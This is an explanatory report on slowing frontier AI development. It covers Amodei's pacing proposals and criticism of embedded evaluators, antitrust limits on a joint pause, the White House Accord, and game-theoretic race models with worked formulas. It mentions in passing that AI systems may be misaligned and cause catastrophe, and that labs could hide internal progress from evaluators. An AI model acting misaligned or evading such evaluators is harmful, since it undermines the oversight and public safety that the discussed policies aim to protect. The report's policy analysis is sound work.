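Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, objects to letting the leading company set the pace. He believes Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf says Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks all three proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way. He would rather the government enforce the law more strictly, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who argues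 that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit those supervisors. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors fund them, they are not independent. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees they work beside earn, many will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop its fraud. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be a real check.

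METR's record partly answers this. It did not charge for testing Claude Mythos 5.2, and in October it publicly said that Anthropic's case against misalignment was far from adequate. But Anthropic can still withdraw the access that such criticism depends on, just as in February it withdrew its promise to pause. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, and in November Amodei asked for a law giving the government power over Anthropic too.

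### Why an agreement between rivals could be illegal

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". American antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that labs could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust action may deter them even when cooperation is clearly beneficial.

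Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is the hardest case under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. The standard example is an agreement to limit output. If three oil companies agree to pump less, a court won't consider their reasons. An agreement between three labs not to train or release stronger models for six months has the same form.

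Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be kinder to AI labs, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation and expose the company to triple damages, class actions by customers, and suits by state attorneys general even if federal officials decide not to sue.

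The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its lab pauses work on it, other labs pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after fixing the problem. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little assurance that the others will pause. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. A formal agreement among the labs carries the most legal risk, because the commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work are also the evidence a prosecutor would need.

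The uncertainty already affects milder cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that antitrust concerns may be keeping labs from testing unreleased systems together. Testing unreleased systems would be far more useful for pacing, since the most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear in internal models first. According to Just Security, labs also avoid cooperating against distillation because of antitrust concerns.

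Proposed remedies differ in how much collaboration they would permit. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the previous administration without replacing them, and have since opened a public inquiry into new ones. CEI, a free-market think tank, has asked them to create *safe harbours*, categories of safety and security work that they would promise not to challenge. In Lawfare, Felstead suggested a smaller change, an announcement by the agencies that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

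Guidance would reduce the legal risk of a full pause but not remove it, because it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required labs to stop at specified capability thresholds, they would be obeying the law, not conspiring. He doesn't want a general antitrust exemption, because the AI industry has real concentration problems and labs could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. A pause between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would also protect their existing products from better ones.

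### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

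- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

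The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord created no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. A lab could meet every duty while training stronger models as quickly as its chips allow, unless an auditor found a problem that took time to fix. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord probably also gives companies little antitrust protection. By Felstead's reasoning, companies are safe when they comply with a binding mandate, but the Accord is voluntary.

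On December 3, the White House set dates for carrying out the agreement. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against.

Amodei wrote in November that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own. The two are most alike on outside evaluation, but an auditor who checks whether controls work does not necessarily see the training process as an employee would. The Accord has nothing comparable to his second step, in which companies agree on limits to speed.

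### Amodei's five principles for a law

On November 30, Amodei proposed that Congress write pacing into law. His five principles are:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that presents an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions.
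3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** When a company develops a significantly more capable model, it must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models that reach certain capability thresholds may not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

This goes well beyond his June proposal, which mainly covered models that companies release. The fourth principle is aimed at a takeoff. If a lab's newest model sped up its research tenfold, the lab would have to wait before using it to build the next one, which would give evaluators time to study it. The lab with the strongest internal model would lose the most, so the rule is hard to explain as a way to protect Anthropic's lead.

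Amodei would also let the states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. But he thinks Anthropic's strategy of leading by example is justified only if competent work and moderate caution can make AI safe, so Amodei has to believe they can. If even the highest standards are inadequate, Mowshowitz argues, getting rivals to compete to meet them doesn't make up for also drawing those rivals into a faster race to superintelligence.

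Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. Embedded evaluators have started work, and the company is trying a 14-day waiting period before using new models for AI research. It also delayed one pretraining run by six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated what such measures would achieve.

| Measure | Median delay in Lifland's model |
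|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, throughout a takeoff | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all office work |
| 14-day wait, throughout a takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's researchers kept working during it, and the later run could use the extra six weeks of improvements. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay. The estimates for the longer waiting period generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Companies could weaken a real rule by arguing that a new model is not "significantly" more capable.

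### Why a domestic slowdown may not be enough

Lifland supports Amodei's first three principles and likes the idea of waiting periods, though he wants longer ones. On the fifth principle, he would prefer to cap the computing power that labs may use for AI research. An inspector can count chips, but whether a model's safeguards have kept up with its capabilities is a matter of judgement, and even METR and Anthropic have disagreed about it. Lifland expects similar disputes whenever the government tries to block a model. He still thinks the government should have that power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

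Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about China. Amodei suggests that the right choices can make the risks very small, and mentions international coordination only briefly. Lifland expects the necessary slowdown to last far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, American labs would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as they could without losing while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

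Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he thinks people can. He also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other means of restraining China. He backs three bills for this purpose, including one on chip security, and has welcomed the hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

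Under Lifland's plan, each month of an American pause uses up a month of the lead, and a government that doubted American intentions might take the pause as a chance to catch up. But his conclusion about international coordination doesn't depend on his pessimism. Even if Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough, that is longer than most estimates of the lead, so Amodei's more optimistic plan probably also needs China's cooperation or much stronger controls than the present ones.

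### What slowing down would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's November 2 securities filing, as reported by Fortune, shows how much the company depends on growth. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes and has little to do with how the business is doing.

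The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic made these commitments expecting sales to keep growing quickly, but quarterly growth had already fallen from about 144 percent to 47 percent. If a pause kept revenue flat for one quarter in which it would otherwise have grown another 47 percent, the company would lose about $8 billion in sales.

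Labs can still slow down despite these commitments. Chips that a lab doesn't use to train stronger models can serve customers or run safety experiments. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would let a company sell a new model immediately while keeping it out of AI research. Anthropic's voluntary measures are mostly of this cheaper kind. Going a year without a better model to sell would cost Anthropic far more if OpenAI and Google kept releasing theirs, because customers could leave. If a law stopped all three, customers would have fewer alternatives, and each company would lose less than it would by pausing alone.

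## What the economic models of 2026 say about the number of labs

How much a lab loses by slowing down alone depends on how many rivals it has and how much they could take from it. Several economists tried to work out this relationship in 2026, starting from the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts part of the pool from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

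A simpler contest than theirs shows why. Suppose n firms share the pool equally, and each spends a fraction x of its part on speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending on speed. If it wins, its AGI is safe with probability 1 − x. A safe win is worth 1 to the firm, and any other outcome is worth nothing. If each rival spends a fraction y on speed, the firm's expected payoff is

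x/(x + (n − 1)y) × (1 − x).

More speed raises the first factor and lowers the second. When every firm makes its best choice and all choose alike, the two effects balance at

x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

With two firms, each spends 33 percent of its share of the pool on speed. With three firms the figure is 40 percent, and with five it is 44 percent. In this example, those percentages are also the risk of doom. The total pool is the same size in each case, so five firms together spend a third more on speed than two do.

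Firms hurry more when they have more rivals because hurrying raises their chance of winning by a larger proportion. With one rival, a firm that doubles its spending on speed raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3, an increase of one-third. With four rivals, the same doubling raises it from 1/5 to 1/3, an increase of two-thirds.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only in markets below a critical size. In larger markets, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

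Suppose a safe win is worth 10, doom costs every firm 40, and the risk of doom is 30 percent. Achieving AGI is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5.

Now suppose two rivals will go ahead whatever the firm does. If the firm stays out, it still faces their risk of doom, which is worth −12. If it joins as one of three equal competitors and the risk stays the same, it also has a one-third chance of the prize, which raises its payoff to about −9.7. Both payoffs are negative, but the firm does better by joining. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works.

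*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when firms choose to deploy AGI. Every player's payoff includes the same loss from catastrophe whichever choice they make, so the loss cancels out of their decisions about timing. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would therefore not change a firm's decision. The argument fails if the firm's own entry makes catastrophe more likely. In the example, the firm would do better to stay out if joining raised the risk from 30 to 36 percent.

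The critical size also affects whether governments should increase or limit firms' resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also lower the risk of doom because the firms can spend more on safety, but above the critical size it raises the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small market. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

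Consolidation removes a rival and gives each remaining firm more resources. Both changes reduce the risk if the market falls below the critical size, but if many firms remain, the extra resources offset part of the benefit of having fewer rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. They say the same of binding commitments by firms and of a cautious public project, which could lead private competitors to take more care.

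In their model, a company also has a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common rules would relieve it of pressure to match its rivals' speed. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such calls "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint". A lab could gain from rules that restrained every leading company equally, whereas David Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting rules that hurt smaller competitors.

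Competition among a lab's customers may have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a lab's AI and pay some of the costs when it is unsafe. More competition among these companies generally leads to more investment in safety. But the paper leaves out catastrophic risks, so its result is better evidence about everyday reliability than about a race to AGI.

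### What one more month is worth to a lab

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models a takeoff that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. At full speed, a lab devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

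Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which misalignment causes a catastrophe. Hazard adds up over time, and if the total is H, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a total of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent.

Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but labs also spend longer with dangerous systems. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V. If V is 8 percent, one more month of delay lowers total hazard by 0.08.

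The other symbols are:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of value a lab loses by arriving a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- B is what each lab's business is worth even if it does not win.
- Π is the extra prize for the lab that wins commercial leadership.
- π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + NB).
- κ is how strongly the contest rewards arriving early. Gan's value is 0.075 per month, at which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

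Suppose N labs are equally advanced and one considers delaying by a month. Its systems cause only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the delay reduces total hazard by V/N. The lab's chance of surviving to collect its payoff rises in the same proportion.

The delay has two costs. The lab loses r because its payoff comes later. It also loses some of its chance of winning, which was 1/N and falls by about κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying that by the prize Π and dividing by the lab's expected value, B + Π/N, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay if

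V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the threshold that a month of delay has to meet. If all labs delay together under a common rule, hazard falls by the full V, no lab's position changes relative to the others, and the condition simplifies to V ≥ r.

### One, two, three and four labs

Gan sets the prize at three times the value of a lab's ordinary business. The prize's share of industry value is then 0.6 with two labs, 0.5 with three and 0.43 with four. For two labs, the hurdle is

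2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 0.6 = 5.0% a month.

| Labs | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

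Gan's own results start at two labs, so the first row comes from setting N to 1, which leaves V ≥ r, the condition for a common rule. A single lab has no rival to lose the prize to, and it bears all the hazard its speed adds. It therefore makes the same choice as three labs under a common rule, with the same 69 months and 6 percent.

Going from three labs to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, and going from two to one cuts it by another 47. In this model, most of the benefit of consolidation comes only with a monopoly, because two labs still compete for the prize.

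Competition for the prize and the sharing of hazard each add a lot to the risk. If the prize did not depend on speed, three labs would take 55 months and face a 12 percent risk. If they still competed for the prize but each had to take into account all the hazard from its own research, the risk would be 33 percent. Liability rules could move labs towards the second case, though a lab can't pay for a disaster that destroys it.

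### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

In Gan's model, when one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level under a common rule, the other two respond by cutting theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The industry's risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is about 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the labs that did not agree to anything. If they hadn't responded, two of the three sources of hazard would be unchanged, and the risk would be about 61 percent. Their response lowers it by only another 4 percentage points, because they are still competing with each other.

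Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan that one firm's commitment will slow its rivals. In Gan's model, the response to a small cut by one lab depends on the size of the prize. Rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so a small cut by one lab would have almost no effect on the others.

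A promise by all three labs to slow down would not hold by itself either. At the pace of the common rule, another month is worth only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent a racing lab demands, so each lab would gain by breaking the promise. The White House Accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it to leave this incentive unchanged. Its audits might lead labs to spend more on safety. But if every lab raised the share it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also race faster, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent, about the same improvement as having two labs instead of three.

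### Why full publication slows everyone

Gan finds one other arrangement that matches a common rule. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier, and no lab could get ahead by doing more research.

Publication also changes how much of the hazard each lab counts. One lab's extra research would speed up everyone's progress, but by only 1/N as much as if all the labs did it. The lab's gain from arriving earlier and the hazard it adds would both shrink by that factor, so it cancels out, leaving V ≥ r.

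Gan's result depends on labs publishing all their research immediately. A lab that published after a few months would have a head start for those months, and one that kept some research private could use it to pull ahead. Gan's model leaves out foreign labs, which could also read everything. It also leaves out the danger that criminals would use the findings, since its hazard covers only misalignment. His result is a reason to share research among competing labs, but it doesn't show that releasing a dangerous model's parameters would be safe.

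### When two firms can pace each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share once and keeps it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as alignment research and institutions improve. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

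A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms advance equally, each firm's profit grows at the net rate α − β.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold. If they *pace*, both advance at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β), and they face no risk. If they race, profits grow at α − β but the firms face a hazard, λ, which is constant in the simplest case. A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) today, and a constant hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate r. The two payoffs are

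pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when r + λ − (α − β) is at least r − g(α − β), which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff, neither firm would stick to pacing, since either could get at least the racing payoff by going at full speed, whatever the other did.

A second cutoff determines whether racing can also be an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose a firm slightly ahead slows down to stay at the threshold while its rival keeps racing to catch up. The rival advances just as fast whether or not the leader slows down, so the leader gives up its own growth, (1 − g)α, and gets a period without risk in return. Slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, both pacing and racing are equilibria.

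Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard λ | Payoff if both pace | Payoff if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. In a similar example in the paper, a firm slightly ahead gets 0.340 by slowing until its rival catches up and 0.345 by racing throughout, so it keeps racing.

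The leading labs' public statements fit this middle case. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei saying in January that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". For labs in the middle case, a reason to expect restraint from each other matters more than punishment for going fast.

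Unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, greater danger makes cooperation easier in this model, because a firm can reduce its own exposure by slowing down. Faster safety research also helps, because firms gain less by racing when the safe speed is nearly as fast as racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to support pacing.

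### How a monopolist compares with two firms

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* always has two firms, so it can't show what happens when one disappears. *Racing to Ruin* comes closer by comparing two firms with a monopolist. Its two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good, and the hazard lasts until both have stopped. If they can see each other's decisions, they take the technology at least as far as the monopolist would, and often further.

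In one example, the hazard grows exponentially with the technology level t, as 0.2 × e^(0.4t). A firm stops when the hazard reaches its proportional gain from further progress. For two firms at the same level, that gain is 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from a larger prize and 0.5 from taking a larger share of it. They can stop together when t is about 3.5. A firm whose rival has made no progress, which Fudenberg and Koh treat as a monopolist, has less of the prize left to win, so it stops when t is about 1.9.

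The total hazard up to those points implies a 78 percent chance of disaster with two firms and 44 percent with the monopolist. The monopolist still takes a large risk because it weighs the danger only against its own profits and ignores the harm to everyone else. The 6 percent for one lab in Gan's model therefore depends on his assumptions about hazard and profit, and a monopoly would not guarantee a risk that low.

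### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh represent internal models by adding a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the firm deploys the capability, rivals can't see it and it brings no profit or risk.

If both firms have promised to pace and one secretly races, its rival notices only after a time L and then races too. By then the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close because both are now going at full speed. A longer lag therefore gives the cheater a larger lasting lead.

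With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula for the cheater's payoff becomes

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, cheating has a payoff of 0.345, compared with 0.40 for pacing. The payoff from cheating reaches 0.40 when the lag, L, is about 0.61, and pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than that. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. But if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag.

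Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the labs could shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this, but only if labs let them tell rivals what those rivals need to know. Anthropic's redactions of METR's November assessment suggest that labs might refuse.

This is consistent with the 2013 finding that teams may take more risk when they know one another's capabilities. The teams in that model choose their precautions only once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can keep changing speed and reward each other for going slowly.

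Even then, transparency can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* models two rival firms that each suspect the other might never stop. When one does stop, the news may take time to reach the other. If trust is very low, they race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, faster news can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Being the first to stop becomes attractive again only when news travels fast enough.

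Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by reporting whether a lab has kept to an agreed speed without revealing how close it is to its rivals. Pacing needs the first kind of information, and the danger identified in the 2013 result comes from the second. In practice the two kinds overlap, since anyone who knows where two labs started and how fast each has moved can estimate the gap.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

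The 18 months and 75 percent for three racing labs are inputs to Gan's model. He takes them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which calls its authors "highly uncertain" and offers the figures "for the sake of example". He then sets κ so that three labs put half their computing power into capability research. From these inputs, the model predicts how much the risk changes under a common rule or with a different number of labs.

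Those changes are smaller if the starting risk is lower. When Gan sets the risk from racing at 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it to 4 percent. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers he cites are 5 to 10 percent, though the surveys don't assume a takeoff at full speed. If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because the labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize for speed.

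The fit also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because the same total danger is packed into a shorter period and each month with dangerous systems is worse. With an 18-month takeoff, another month reduces hazard by 10.8 percent through safety knowledge and adds 2.6 percent through exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4 percent. A lab whose rivals all spent 50 percent would then do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible.

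This is a serious weakness, since the median forecasts that Gan cites for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months. But labs could still face pressure to race in a short takeoff. If κ stays at 0.075, labs in a 9-month takeoff spend the maximum of 95 percent on capability research and finish in 7 months, with a 77 percent risk. A common rule would still cut the risk to about 10 percent.

The table also assumes that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard if all labs keep the same pace. Gan also tries assuming that each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. His formula then gives a hurdle of 7.5 percent for two labs, a peak of 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. With five labs, each would go no faster than with two, but together they would create two and a half times as much hazard. In the cases he calculates, from one to five labs, total risk still rises with the number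 of labs.

For a single lab, this alternative gives a hurdle of 0.75 percent, a takeoff of 55 months and a risk of about 4 percent. The single lab goes faster than three labs under a common rule, but the risk is lower because there is one source of hazard instead of three. Gan's main version is more accurate if labs would tend to fail for the same reasons.

In both versions, each lab has its own fixed supply of computing power, so a fall in the number of labs represents closures rather than mergers. Both versions also assume that a month of safety research is equally useful at every level of capability. A lab taking 69 months would spend much of that time with relatively weak models. The AI Futures Project objects to fixed limits on research because they gain most of their time early, when it is least valuable. If the most useful safety research needs stronger models, as Anthropic argues,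 such a long slowdown would achieve less than Gan calculates.

Foreign competition matters even more. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Gan finds that if a common rule can delay the end of the takeoff by only 12 months, the takeoff takes 30 months under the best such rule and the risk is 47 percent, compared with 28 months and 53 percent for two racing labs. A common rule for three labs would then do only slightly better than removing one lab and letting the other two race. A lone American lab would face the same 12-month limit.

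### What a leader does with its power

These models all treat a disaster as something that hurts every firm. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the danger is doom. In Gan's, it is misalignment, and the labs' payoffs exclude both customers' gains and the public's losses. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about profits, so a permanent lead only makes a firm richer. Like the 2013 model, none of them includes a loss for the case where a leader builds AI that works as intended and uses it against everyone else.

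Adding that danger changes the comparison in two ways. First, power over others would make winning more valuable, so labs would race harder. When Gan raises the prize's share of industry value from one half to three quarters, three labs spend the maximum on capability research and their risk rises to 81 percent. Second, a single lab would have that power without racing for it.

A rough calculation shows how likely abuse would have to be to cancel the advantage of a single lab. Suppose three racing labs would never abuse their power, while a lone lab that avoids catastrophe does so with probability a. With Gan's main figures, the two arrangements are equally dangerous when

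0.058 + 0.942a = 0.75,

which gives a = 73 percent. With his lower figures, 3.8 percent under a common rule and 25 percent in a race, the answer is 22 percent. If three labs might abuse their power as well, a would have to be higher. If China's progress prevented the lone lab from going slowly, a lower figure would be enough. A common rule for several labs has the same effect on misalignment in Gan's model as a monopoly, and it leaves other labs in place to resist a leader that abuses its position.
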